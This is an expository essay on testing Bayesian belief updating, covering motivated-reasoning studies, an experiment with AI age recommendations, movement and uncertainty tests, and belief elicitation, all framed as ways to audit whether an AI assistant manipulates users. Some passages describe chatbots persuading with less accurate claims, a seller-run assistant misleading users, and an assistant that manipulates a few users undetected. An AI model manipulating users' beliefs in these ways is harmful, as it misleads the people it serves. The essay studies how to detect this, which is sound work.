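People engage in motivated reasoning when what they want to be true affects how they handle evidence. Political scientists have looked for it by showing partisans information that is identical except for its politics. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, examine the two standard designs. In one, participants read about a study with the same methods but a conclusion that either suits or offends their politics. In the other, participants read the same information, but the party endorsing it varies. Tappin and colleagues object that both designs change more than the participant's motivation.

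A calculation shows how this can happen in the first design. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a policy works and thinks any given study has a 50% chance of being sound. She assumes that a sound study reports the truth 95% of the time and an unsound one is right half the time. If the study finds that the policy works, Bayes' rule raises her confidence that the study is sound to 63%. If it finds that the policy fails, her confidence drops to 22%. A reader who starts out 10% sure that the policy works reacts in the opposite way. Both readers seem to judge the methods by the conclusion, although both want only the truth. In the death penalty study, supporters' and opponents' ratings of the research differed by about 2.5 points on a 17-point scale, which this kind of reasoning could also explain.

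Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, argued that the same problem affects research on climate opinion. People who only want to be accurate can still disagree about which sources are credible. Someone who dismisses a report by climate scientists may be protecting a political identity or may simply distrust climate scientists.

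Andrew Little's *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* shows that, for a natural model of motivated belief, every motivated reasoner has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent" who would hold identical beliefs after any signal. Suppose a person's initial evidence supports even odds on a policy, but wishful thinking multiplies her odds by 3. If she then reads a report with a likelihood ratio of 1/4, her odds are 1 × 3 × 1/4 = 0.75, a probability of about 43%. An unbiased person who started with odds of 3 would also end at 0.75. Asking for their priors doesn't distinguish them, because wishful thinking affects her answer too and both report 75%. Further messages don't distinguish them either, because her odds still include the same factor of 3.

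The result counts equally against those who defend the public's rationality, because finding a Bayesian explanation for partisans' beliefs is no evidence that their reasoning isn't motivated.

Some experiments avoid the problem by supplying the likelihood. Thaler, for example, gave people messages that were equally likely to be true whichever way they pointed. Most political information isn't like that, so Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, looked for a test that works with realistic arguments. Their test relies on likelihood ratios having the same product in any order. If a party endorsement makes people read later arguments in a biased way, an endorsement shown first should have more effect than one shown last.

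Their first experiment used real ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties. An endorsement from a participant's own party moved her voting intention more than twice as much as an argument in favour did. It made no difference whether the endorsement came first or last, which is evidence against the partisan bias that many readers would infer from this result. In their second experiment, participants had to argue for or against a proposition. When they learned their side only after reading the information, participants on the "for" side were more likely than those on the "against" side to say they would support the proposition at the ballot, by about 7%. When they knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%.

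The second result is good evidence of bias, although Little and Nunnari acknowledge that order can also matter for other reasons, such as the tendency to remember the first and last items on a list. The null result in the first experiment is harder to interpret, because wishful thinking that multiplies a person's odds by 3 has the same effect in any order. The test can therefore detect a bias that an endorsement triggers, but not one the person had all along.

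### Most drivers above the median

Benoît and Dubra (2011) showed in *Apparent Overconfidence* that a group isn't proven overconfident just because most of its members rate themselves above the median. Psychologists have often cited such results as proof because only half of any group can be above its median. In Svenson's 1981 survey, *Are We All Less Risky and More Skillful Than Our Fellow Drivers?*, for example, 88% of a group of American students considered themselves safer than the median driver.

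Suppose that drivers in the better half never cause accidents, while 40% of drivers in the worse half cause one in their first year. At first, no driver knows which half they are in. After a year, the 20% of drivers who have caused an accident know that they are in the worse half. Each of the other 80% should think there is a 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% chance of being in the better half. So 80% of drivers correctly judge that they are probably better than the median.

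If drivers are Bayesian and know how common accidents are, the probabilities they assign to being in the better half must average 50% across the population. If a share x of them all assign a probability of at least q, then x times q can't exceed 0.5. So if 88% of drivers place themselves in the better half, some of that 88% must be less than 57% sure of it. A survey that asks only whether drivers are above the median can't test this, because it doesn't measure how sure they are.

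Benoît, Dubra and Moore later asked for probabilities in two experiments with easy quizzes, described in *Does the Better-than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* (2015). They found more confidence than any rational population with a good understanding of the quizzes could have. But requiring a good understanding is an assumption about people's likelihoods. If every driver in the example wrongly believed that 90% of bad drivers cause an accident in their first year, those with a clean record would apply Bayes' rule correctly and be 91% sure that they were in the better half.

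### Do Bayesian models in psychology explain too much?

By 2010, psychologists had built Bayesian models of perception, language, memory and reasoning, and critics had begun to ask whether any behaviour could count against them. Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, complained that many of the researchers building these models paid too little attention to psychological mechanisms and to measuring the environments that people were supposedly adapted to. Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, argued that researchers could make almost any behaviour look optimal by adjusting the prior, the likelihood and the goals they attributed to people after seeing the data. They added that researchers rarely checked whether a simpler non-Bayesian model would fit as well.

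Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* that Bayesian modelling is a framework for building theories, which researchers judge by how productive it is, while individual models make specific predictions that can fail. They also said that researchers can use such a model without believing that people are optimal.

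The work on polarization partly supports both sides. Jern and colleagues could explain the death penalty data with two quite different models, as Bowers and Davis would expect. But when they fixed the assumptions in advance and ran the medical experiment, their predictions could fail, and some did. I think the defenders' reply is adequate for science, because researchers can try many models over many years. But an auditor has to reach a verdict on one system and its users, and can't get one from a framework that leaves the likelihood open.

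### Sixty thousand beliefs about faces

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (July 2026), the economists Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid reported an experiment with unusually good data for settling such questions. They recorded participants' beliefs before and after every message and could also measure how the source of the messages actually behaved.

Each of 377 US residents saw 160 photographs of faces, half of people over 21 and half of people under 21. For each face, participants used a slider to report the probability that the person was over 21. They then saw a recommendation from an "AI Assistant", either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could move the slider again. Each participant's chance of a bonus depended on one randomly chosen report, from before or after a recommendation, under a payment rule designed to reward truthful answers. The experiment produced 60,252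 pairs of beliefs, excluding 68 rounds in which time ran out.

The recommendations came from an image model that was correct for 76% of the faces, while participants' own first reports were correct about 62% of the time. The experimenters told 189 participants nothing about the model. They told the other 188 its overall accuracy and its accuracy for people over 21 (83%) and under 21 (70%).

Participants left their belief unchanged in 78.6% of the pairs. When the recommendation agreed with an extreme prior, the average change was less than one percentage point. When it contradicted an extreme prior, the change was large:

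- Among priors of 10% or less, an "Over 21" recommendation raised the average from 2.5% to 31.8%.
- Among priors of 90% or more, an "Under 21" recommendation lowered the average from 97.6% to 77.6%.

Participants whose priors were just on the wrong side of 50% moved by about 8 points. Giving participants information about the AI's accuracy hardly changed these results, perhaps partly because it hardly changed their estimates of that accuracy. In a survey afterwards, the average estimate was 68% among those who had received the information and 67% among those who hadn't.

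Applying Bayes' rule to the disclosed figures gives almost the opposite pattern. The image model outputs "Over 21" for about 83% of people over 21 and 30% of people under 21, a likelihood ratio of about 2.75. That output should raise a prior probability of 2.5% that someone is over 21 to only 6.6%, but a prior of 45% to 69%.

Kovach and colleagues compared three models of what people were doing. The quasi-Bayesian model keeps the structure of Bayes' rule but lets people give too much or too little weight to each part:

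posterior odds = c × (prior odds)^b × (likelihood ratio)^a

Bayes' rule is the case where a, b and c are all 1. The best fit had a = 0.51 and b = 0.78, so participants underweighted both the recommendation and their own prior.

Under Ke, Wu and Zhao's contraction rule, a person moves a fixed fraction of the way from her prior to a target that depends only on the recommendation. The rule doesn't use likelihoods. After "Over 21", the fitted target was 85% and the fraction was 30%.

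In weighted inertial updating, "More likely Over 21" means that the probability of "Over 21" is at least 50%. A person's belief stays the same if their prior is already at least 50%, and otherwise moves part of the way to 50% (56% of the way in the best fit). The table applies the fitted models to an "Over 21" recommendation.

| | Starting at 2.5% | Starting at 45% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bayes' rule with the disclosed figures | 7% | 69% |
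| Quasi-Bayesian model | 10% | 62% |
| Contraction rule | 27% | 57% |
| Weighted inertial updating | 29% | 48% |
| Participants, on average | 32% | about 53% |

Across all the data, the quasi-Bayesian model captured 42% of the predictable variation, while weighted inertial updating and the contraction rule each captured about 91%. Weighted inertial updating has one adjustable number, the quasi-Bayesian model has three, and the contraction rule has four. However, when Kovach and colleagues sorted participants into two types, the quasi-Bayesian model described about a third of them better than a more flexible version of inertial updating did.

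Kovach and colleagues say that the experiment has no unique Bayesian benchmark, even for the participants who knew the accuracy figures, so the results don't establish that most participants weren't Bayesian. The participant's judgment and the image model's recommendation are based on the same photograph, while the figures of 83% and 70% are averages over all the photographs. Someone looking at a very young face needs to know how often the image model outputs "Over 21" for people over 21 *who look like this*, and how often it does so for people under 21 who look like this. Nobody gave participants those numbers. The calculation with 2.75 leaves them out because it assumes that, within each true age group, the image model's recommendation is unrelated to what the participant saw.

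Without that assumption, every face can have its own likelihood ratio. Going from 2.5% to 31.8% takes a ratio of about 18, and going from 45% to 53% takes about 1.4. It is easy to invent a reason for the difference. For example, an AI that contradicts an obvious impression may have noticed something important. With unrestricted ratios, the model fits almost any change.

The exception is a change from certainty. Participants often moved a long way from extreme priors when the AI contradicted them. Learning about the AI over the 160 rounds couldn't explain this either, because a Bayesian who gives something zero probability will keep it at zero whatever they learn about the source. Kovach and colleagues therefore count these changes as evidence against even the flexible Bayesian account.

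This evidence is good but not conclusive, because people who reported 0% may have been rounding. Going from 0.5% to 30% would take a likelihood ratio of about 85, which is hard to believe for an image model with 76% accuracy but mathematically possible. The quasi-Bayesian model also still did worse than its rivals when Kovach and colleagues allowed for hidden priors slightly above 0% or below 100%.

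The results are clearer under the accurate standard. Because the image model's recommendations are known for every face, Kovach and colleagues could estimate how it behaved at different levels of participants' priors and use those estimates in Bayes' rule. The predictions had an average squared error of 0.0530, barely better than the 0.0548 they got from the overall averages, while the contraction rule and inertial updating both had errors of 0.0336. So participants did not respond to the AI as Bayes' rule prescribes given the AI's actual behavior. They may still have followed Bayes' rule given their own beliefs about the AI, but nobody measured what they expected it to recommend for each face.

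### A chatbot that persuades with facts

Conversations with chatbots are harder to interpret than recommendations about faces. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 people in the UK on 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the claims less accurate.

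The study can be read as showing that people learned. They moved further when they received more information, as we would expect if they were responding to evidence. Suppose someone hears twenty claims in favour of a policy and goes from 40% to 50% confident that it would reduce crime. Her odds have risen by a factor of 1.5. If she treats the claims as independent, this only requires her to think that each was about 2% more probable if the policy works than if it doesn't. That is so little trust that it would be hard to call her gullible.

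The same conversation can also be read as manipulation. The model had instructions to argue for one side. If it could have produced twenty equally impressive claims for a policy that doesn't work, partly by getting facts wrong, then the likelihood ratio for the whole conversation is 1 and she should have stayed at 40%. On this reading, the claims persuade her because they arrive faster than she can check them and because she doesn't allow for what the model left out.

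We can't tell from the accuracy scores which of these readings is correct, because a list of true and false claims doesn't show how readily the model could have made an equally good case for a bad policy. The study also didn't measure how readily participants thought it could.

A further difficulty is that the study measured how much people agreed with political positions, and agreement isn't a probability. Someone may support a policy more strongly because she now thinks it is more likely to reduce crime, or because the conversation made her care more about crime. Bayes' rule gives a benchmark only for the change in her belief about what the policy would do.

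## What can be tested without knowing the prior or the likelihood?

An auditor who has only a record of people's beliefs can still test whether those beliefs move too much or too little on average. Someone who follows Bayes' rule changes her mind because she is learning something, so if her beliefs keep swinging, she should also be getting closer to certainty. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, expressed this idea as an equation that holds for every prior and likelihood. Applying it to data requires the further assumption that people are right on average about what messages to expect.

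### Movement and uncertainty

Suppose a message takes a person's belief from p to q. Augenblick and Rabin define *movement* as the squared change, (q − p)², and *uncertainty* as the belief times one minus the belief. Uncertainty is 0.25 for someone at 50% and zero for someone who is certain either way. For a Bayesian, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The proof has four steps:

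1. Subtract the fall in uncertainty from the movement. The result is the excess movement: (q − p)² − p(1 − p) + q(1 − q).
2. Multiply this out. The q² terms cancel, and the rest equals (2p − 1)(p − q).
3. Average over the messages she might receive. Her starting belief p is the same whichever message comes, and a Bayesian's posteriors average to her prior. So p − q averages to zero, and the excess does too.
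4. Add up the excess over a series of messages. Each has an expected excess of zero, so the total does as well.

If she eventually learns the truth, her final uncertainty is zero, so her expected total movement is p(1 − p), where p is her starting belief. This holds whatever messages she receives on the way.

In Augenblick and Rabin's example, someone watches two tosses of a fair coin and keeps track of the probability that both will be heads.

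| Tosses | Belief that both are heads | Movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The four outcomes are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16. Her initial uncertainty was 1/4 × 3/4, which is also 3/16. The equation holds only for the average, and no single outcome has a movement of 3/16.

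We have to square the changes. If we added up their absolute values instead, a Bayesian's total could exceed any limit we chose, almost every time.

### What one person's record can show

Augenblick and Rabin also imagine a voter, Abigail, whose belief that the Republicans will win the next US presidential election goes from 35% to 54%, then to 78%, then to 44%. Her movement is 0.19² + 0.24² + 0.34² = 0.209. Her uncertainty rises slightly, by 0.019, from 0.2275 to 0.2464.

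This doesn't show whether Abigail is Bayesian, because her record need not be unusual for a Bayesian. If a Bayesian at 35% expected either to reach 54% or to learn that the Republicans would lose, she would give reaching 54% a 0.35/0.54 = 65% chance. If she then expected either to reach 78% or to learn that they would lose, she would give reaching 78% a 69% chance. If at 78% she expected either to drop to 44% or to learn that they would win, she would give the drop a 39% chance. Multiplying these gives an 18% chance of exactly Abigail's sequence.

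More extreme records do count as evidence. For someone who starts at 50%, the expected total movement is at most 0.25. Movement can't be negative, so a total of 5 or more has at most a 5% probability, because 5% of 5 is already 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin lower this cutoff to 2.69 by limiting how much the total can vary, and to 2.07 with a more complicated proof. Their numerical work suggests the real cutoff is about 1.31. Going from 50% to 90%, down to 10% and back to 90% gives 1.44, so a conversation would need swings of about this size to look suspicious.

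There is no cutoff for too little movement. Suppose a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe, and every day of a long campaign carries the same small risk of one. A Bayesian who starts out 50% confident that he will win becomes slightly more confident after each quiet day. Half the time no gaffe happens, and she reaches certainty with almost no movement. So if an assistant leads a user from 50% to near certainty in a hundred small steps, the record of the user's beliefs could easily have come from a Bayesian.

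### Pooling many records

The test becomes much stronger with many records. The auditor averages the excess over all changes of belief, and an average more than about two standard errors from zero is evidence against Bayesian updating. The records can cover different people, topics and conversation lengths, and the auditor doesn't need a report after every message. If a user reports her belief only after every second message, the auditor treats each pair of messages as a single message.

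The number of observations is a poor guide to whether the sample is large enough, because a long run of tiny changes, like the days without a gaffe, can make a Bayesian look biased. Based on simulations, Augenblick and Rabin suggest using the test only if the total movement in the data is at least 3. To reach that total, an auditor would need 19 changes from 20% to 60%, which contribute 0.16 each, or 1,200 changes of 5 percentage points, which contribute 0.0025 each.

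The claims must vary as well as the people. The honest assistant failed the averaging condition when the auditor looked at only one true claim, and its users can fail this test for the same reason. They start at 20%. Those who hear about a favourable trial go to 60%, an excess of 0.24, and the others go to 10%, an excess of −0.06. Across many supplements, a fifth of which work, the average excess is zero. But if the auditor studies only one supplement and it happens to work, 60% of users hear about the trial and the average excess is 0.12. Even with ten thousand records about that supplement, the auditor would wrongly conclude that the users had made mistakes.

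Random errors in people's reports push the result upwards. On average, they add twice the variance of the error for each pair of reports, so errors with a standard deviation of 5 points add 0.005. The effect was fairly small in Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, which divided the average movement by the average fall in uncertainty. This ratio should be 1 for a Bayesian. It was 1.022 when 95% of the reports from someone whose belief was 50% fell within a range 10 points wide, and 1.084 when the range was 20 points wide. Rounding had a small and erratic effect in most cases, though rounding to the nearest 10% raised the ratio to 1.094.

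They applied the test to three sets of data:

| Source of the beliefs | Data | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volunteer forecasters | 593,218 beliefs about 291 world events | 1.20 |
| Fangraphs, a website that predicts baseball games | 926,083 beliefs about 11,753 games | 0.93 |
| Betfair, a betting market | 7.4 million prices on 286,257 sporting events | 1.05, or 1.01 without very small trades |

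The beliefs of the 3,408 forecasters, which date from 2011 to 2014, moved 20% more than they should have. Random error probably doesn't explain this, since it would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for someone at 50%. Forecasters whose beliefs moved too much in one half of the year also tended to move too much in the other, with a correlation of 0.55 when people with more reports were given more weight.

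No chatbot was advising these forecasters, so people can fail the test badly without any influence from an AI system. Even small mistakes can cause a failure. In one simulation, a person's beliefs moved 14% too much because she slightly underweighted her prior odds, raising them to the power 0.95 at each step. To learn anything about an assistant, an auditor would have to compare its users with people who read about the same claims elsewhere.

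### Mistakes that cancel out

The formula (2p − 1)(p − q) is positive when a belief moves towards 50% and negative when it moves further away. The test therefore measures whether people drift towards or away from 50%, and it can miss an assistant that pushes everyone's beliefs in the same direction, whether up or down.

Suppose an assistant raises every user's belief by 20 points, and half the users start at 30% and half at 70%. Those who go from 30% to 50% have an excess of 0.08, and those who go from 70% to 90% have an excess of −0.08, so the average excess is zero. If everyone starts at 50%, the excess after one message is zero wherever they end up. In Molavi's example, a quarter of a population goes from 50% to 80% and the rest become certain. Movement and the fall in uncertainty are both 0.21, so this population passes the test.

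Checking whether the average belief stays the same would catch both groups. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at finding some mistakes. In one simulation, people updated correctly but started at 60% when they should have started at 50%. With 100 records, the movement test rejected Bayesian updating 6% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, while a test of the average change in belief rejected it 52% of the time. The movement test was better at detecting four common biases, including giving too little weight to the prior and overreacting to new evidence.

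Mistakes can also cancel out over time. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2023) applied the same equation to more than 5 million bets on sports and more than 4 million daily prices of stock-index options. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and each piece of news revealed little, and too little near the end, when news revealed more. In a laboratory experiment with controlled evidence, people treated very weak signals as about twice as strong as they were. A chatbot that offers many weak arguments could therefore move people's beliefs too much even if every argument is honest.

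A user who misses a message also passes this test, because she looks like a Bayesian who never received it. So an assistant that buries a warning where nobody reads it passes the test, even though it violates the guarantee.

The test also requires beliefs expressed as probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of numerical estimates, however erratic, could be very likely for some Bayesian unless we know how uncertain she was about the quantity. Ratings of agreement with a policy are also unsuitable because they aren't probabilities.

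### The hidden assumption

The equation is true for any Bayesian if we average over messages using her own probabilities for them. An auditor can't see those probabilities and has to average over the messages that actually occur. The two averages agree only if her prior and her model of the messages are right on average, so a user who updates perfectly on a wrong model can fail the test.

The table applies the test to three assistants. A fifth of all supplements work. Every user starts out 20% confident that a supplement works and assumes her assistant is the honest one, so her confidence rises to 60% if she hears about a trial and falls to 10% if she doesn't.

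| Assistant | Mentions a trial if it works / if it doesn't | Average excess | Average excess with the truth added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 60% / 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Run by the seller | 90% / 90% | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Picks users at random | 20% / 20% | 0 | 0.08 |

In the last column, the auditor ends each record with the truth, entered as 100% if the supplement works and 0% if it doesn't. Augenblick and Rabin recommend this where possible because it detects many people whose beliefs are consistent with each other but come from the wrong model. Here it detects the assistant that picks users at random, whose messages are worthless but arrive as often as users expect. The auditor can do this only for claims whose truth they can find out.

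Under the subjective standard, a failure doesn't show that the assistant broke the guarantee. Each of the seller's users applied Bayes' rule correctly to her own prior and likelihood, so every message passes, but the group still fails by 0.21.

A failure is more informative under the accurate standard. If users' priors match how often supplements work, and every posterior is the one Bayes' rule gives with the true message process, the expected excess is zero. A failure therefore shows that either the priors or some of the posteriors were wrong. Wrong priors alone can cause a failure. If only 5% of supplements worked, the honest assistant's users would have an average excess of about −0.02, even though they understood its messages perfectly. A small failure may also be within the tolerance. For users who start at 20%, a tolerance of 5 points allows an average excess of up to 0.03 after one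 message.

The test doesn't contradict Molavi's theorem that Bayes' rule alone rules out almost nothing, because the theorem lets people be wrong about how often each message arrives, while the test assumes they are right. Even the cutoffs for one person's record depend on this assumption. A Bayesian who starts at 50% must think a total movement above 5 is improbable, but a source she misunderstands could produce that much movement every time.

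### Messages that should change nothing

Another way to avoid measuring likelihoods is to send a message that has a likelihood ratio of 1 for any Bayesian. Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, found a way to do this that requires only one number from each person:

1. A participant estimates a quantity, such as the US murder rate in 2016. She gives her median, the number that she thinks the truth is equally likely to be above or below, under a payment rule that rewards an honest answer.
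2. A computer picks one of two sources at random. "True News" always tells the truth and "Fake News" never does. The source tells her that the answer is greater or less than her estimate, but she doesn't know which source it is.
3. She gives the probability that the message came from True News.

Suppose the message is "greater". True News sends it if the answer is above her median, and Fake News sends it if the answer is below. She thinks the two cases are equally likely, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and she learns nothing about the source. The same is true of "less". A Bayesian will trust both messages equally, whatever she believes about crime. So will someone who generally overweights or underweights evidence, because raising a likelihood ratio of 1 to any power leaves it at 1.

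The design also partly solves the problem that wishful thinking can look like a different prior. If wishful thinking has already shifted a participant's median, the message shifts with it, so any remaining difference in trust must come from how she reads the message.

Thaler ran the experiment in 2018 with 987 Americans who passed attention checks. On nine political topics, participants rated messages that suited their party 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't (standard error 0.6 points). The gap was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans. Trust in messages about neutral topics fell between trust in the two kinds of political messages.

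Participants also trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News on the political topics. Fake News always tells people that the truth lies further in the direction of their error, and those errors tend to suit their politics. Participants who could revise their estimates were more likely to move away from the average estimate than towards it, so the messages polarized them even though they contained no information. The main results held in a preregistered replication a year later.

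The test is weakest in its assumption that participants report their true medians. If a participant thinks the truth has a 54.5% chance of exceeding the number she reports, and she is a Bayesian with no other reason to favour either source, she will give "greater" a 54.5% chance of being true and "less" a 45.5% chance, a gap of 9 percentage points. But this error could explain Thaler's result only if participants' estimates consistently favoured the other party more than their real beliefs did. Thaler considers that this might happen if people think harder after seeing the message and arrive at a belief that suits their party better. However, participants spent about the same time on welcome and unwelcome messages. The results were also similar for estimates exactly halfway between a participant's upper and lower bounds, where confusing the median with the mean should matter less.

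An auditor could build questions like this for a chatbot. A user might estimate how many minutes sooner people in a trial fell asleep after taking a supplement. The assistant would then tell her that the real figure is higher or lower, and she would know that a coin toss decided whether it told the truth. Some users would get the bare statement, and others the same statement in the assistant's warmest, most confident style. If the style doesn't depend on the coin toss, it carries no information, so a Bayesian should give both versions a 50% chance of being true. If users trusted the warmer version more, the auditor would have good evidence of influence that Bayes' rule can't justify.

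This experiment wouldn't work for most of what a chatbot writes. If the assistant describes the trial itself, the description can change what the user believes about the answer, and her earlier median no longer determines the likelihood ratio. The questions also need numerical answers that the auditor can check. And users would have to accept that the assistant lies half the time, which they don't assume in ordinary use. The experiment could show that an assistant's style influences people, but not how far its everyday messages move them beyond what the evidence supports.

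### When the auditor and the users start from different beliefs

The movement test can fail when users' priors don't match how often the claims are true. A result about Bayesians who disagree provides a test without this weakness. *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2021) considers two people who have different priors but both know how probable each message is under each hypothesis. If there are only two hypotheses, the first person should expect the second person's belief to move towards the first person's prior on average, but not past it, and to move further if the messages are more informative.

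Suppose an auditor gives a supplement a 60% chance of working and a user gives it 20%. Both know that the honest assistant mentions a trial for 60% of supplements that work and 10% of those that don't. The auditor therefore thinks there is a 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40% chance that the assistant will mention a trial. The user's estimate will rise to 60% if it does and fall to 10% if it doesn't. So the auditor expects the user's estimate to average 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%, while the user expects no change on average. If both knew that the assistant instead mentioned a trial for 90% of the supplements that work and 5% of those that don't, the auditor would expect the user's estimate to average 47%.

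The user expects the honest assistant to lower the auditor's belief from 60% to 50%. Both therefore expect their disagreement to shrink from 40 points to 30. A particular message can still widen a disagreement. For example, a message with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises a 1% belief to 9% and a 10% belief to 53%.

The most useful case is when the auditor knows the answer, and so in effect has a prior of 0% or 100%. Kartik and colleagues point out that with two hypotheses, their theorem is equivalent to an earlier result by Francetich and Kreps: if a claim is true, a Bayesian's expected belief in it is at least as high as her prior. Likewise, if the claim is false, her expected belief is no higher than her prior. So if users understand an assistant's messages, their average belief in false claims shouldn't rise, whatever their priors were.

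If average belief in false claims rises by more than the tolerance, the accurate standard has failed for at least some users. The seller's assistant raises average belief in useless supplements from 20% to 55%, while the honest assistant lowers it to 15%. Costello and colleagues instructed chatbots to promote conspiracy theories, and participants' average belief in them rose. If the theories were false and participants' ratings were probabilities, that rise was a failure under the accurate standard. The test still misses the assistant that picks users at random, because that assistant leaves average belief at 20%. Users who overreact to honest messages could also cause a failure.

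### Why a single conversation can't pass or fail

These tests measure averages over many cases, so they can miss serious mistakes that are rare. Suppose an assistant is honest with 99 users out of 100 and manipulates the other into raising their belief in a claim from 20% to 60%, using a message that has no evidential value. This adds only 0.0024 to the average excess. Among users the assistant treats honestly, the excess has a standard deviation of 0.12, so an auditor would need about 10,000 conversations, each about a different claim, before an average of 0.0024 was two standard errors from zero. Errors of 5 percentage points in people's reports of their beliefs would add 0.005, about twice the effect of the manipulation. Recording people's beliefs after every turn of a conversation would supply more data, but also more reporting errors.

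Even a clear failure wouldn't show which users the assistant had manipulated. A user who goes from 20% to 60% has an excess of 0.24 whether the change came from an honest account of a trial or a misleading sales pitch.

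## How well can a person's prior be elicited?

Tests that need neither a prior nor a likelihood only let an auditor evaluate an assistant's record across thousands of users. To evaluate its effect on one user, the auditor has to know what she believed before she read the assistant's message. The obvious way to find out is to ask her beforehand. Economists call this elicitation, and they usually pay people in a way that rewards truthful answers.

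### Paying for honest answers

The simplest payment rule rewards the user for exaggerating. Suppose the auditor pays her r dollars if the supplement works and 1 − r dollars if it doesn't, where r is the probability she reports. If she thinks the probability is 20%, reporting 20% earns her 68 cents on average (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), but reporting 0% earns her 80 cents.

Under a *proper scoring rule*, a person expects to earn the most by reporting exactly what she believes. The standard example is the quadratic rule, which pays a dollar minus the square of her error. For a reported probability r, she receives 1 − (1 − r)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − r² dollars if it is false.

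The proof takes three steps:

1. If she believes p, she expects to lose p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r².
2. Multiplying this out gives r² − 2pr + p, which equals (r − p)² + p(1 − p).
3. Her report has no effect on p(1 − p). The other term, (r − p)², is zero if she reports p and positive if she reports anything else.

So honesty is optimal, and misreporting by 10 percentage points costs her 0.1² dollars, or one cent.

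The proof assumes that she cares only about her average earnings. Most people dislike risk, and the quadratic rule lets them avoid it by reporting 50%, which pays 75 cents whatever happens. For example, if her satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment and she believes 20%, her best report is 26%.

*The Binarized Scoring Rule*, by Hossain and Okui, removes this distortion by rewarding accuracy with a higher chance of winning a prize. In the quadratic version, she wins if her squared error is smaller than a random number between 0 and 1. Her chance of winning is 1 − (1 − r)² if the claim is true and 1 − r² if it is false, so the same proof applies. Her attitude to risk no longer matters because she either wins the prize or doesn't, so anyone who wants to win should report honestly.

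Both rules need someone to find out whether the claim is true. An auditor can pay people for their beliefs about a supplement once a good trial has tested it, but may never be able to settle a bet on a disputed economic policy.

### What people do when they see the incentives

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested the binarized rule on a question with a known answer. They told students the probability that a random draw would select a red urn instead of a blue one, for example two chances in ten, and asked them to report that probability while it was on the screen. They told everyone that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning $8, but how much they explained about the payment varied between groups of about 60 students.

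| What participants knew about the payment | Wrong reports | Wrong reports when the probability wasn't 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only that accuracy gives the best chance | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| Also a verbal description of the rule | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Also the exact chances of winning, with a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| Also the exact chances of winning, without a calculator | 41.5% | 52.8% |

Participants who saw the exact chances without a calculator also tended to err towards 50%. This is tempting because it raises the chance of winning in the unlikely case by more than it lowers it in the likely one. Someone who knows the probability that the urn is red is 20% has a 36% chance of winning if it is red and a 96% chance if it is blue. Reporting 30% changes these to 51% and 91%, and her overall chance falls only from 84% to 83%.

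Another group learned their chances of winning only from feedback after each round. Their rate of wrong reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Participants' attitudes to risk didn't predict who misreported. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the same data and confirmed the pull towards the centre.

The bias is large enough to matter in an audit. Danz and colleagues estimate that, for true probabilities of 20% and 80%, reports moved 29% of the way to 50% on average. A user who believes 20% would then report about 29%. If she reads a message with a likelihood ratio of 6, Bayes' rule gives 60% from her actual prior but 71% from her reported one. If she correctly ends at 60% and reports it accurately, the assistant appears to have moved her 11 points too little.

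It also affects beliefs that people form for themselves. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study of gender and competition, asking participants how likely it was that they had come first in a group of four. When participants didn't see the exact chances, men were 15 points more confident than women who had performed equally well. When participants saw the chances, the difference was 4 points and not statistically significant.

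An auditor could tell people that it pays to answer honestly, without giving the figures. Danz and colleagues found that this gave the most accurate data, but they were uncomfortable recommending it because people are supposed to respond to the incentive itself. If reports get worse as people learn what the incentive is, the reassurance may help more than the payment rule. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared several payment rules with unpaid questions online. 190researchblog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* reports that the rules' theoretical advantages did not always produce better data. I would therefore start with an unpaid question, particularly for claims that nobody can settle.

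### When money is worth more if the claim is false

Even a person who understands the payment perfectly may have good reason to misreport. Suppose the user owns shares in the company that makes the supplement. She will have $30,000 if it works and $10,000 if it doesn't. On the common assumption that an extra dollar is worth less to a richer person, in proportion to her wealth, a dollar is worth three times as much to her if the supplement fails. She will therefore shade her report to earn more in that case. Repeating the proof with each payment weighted by its value to her gives:

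reported odds = prior odds × (value of money if true / value of money if false)

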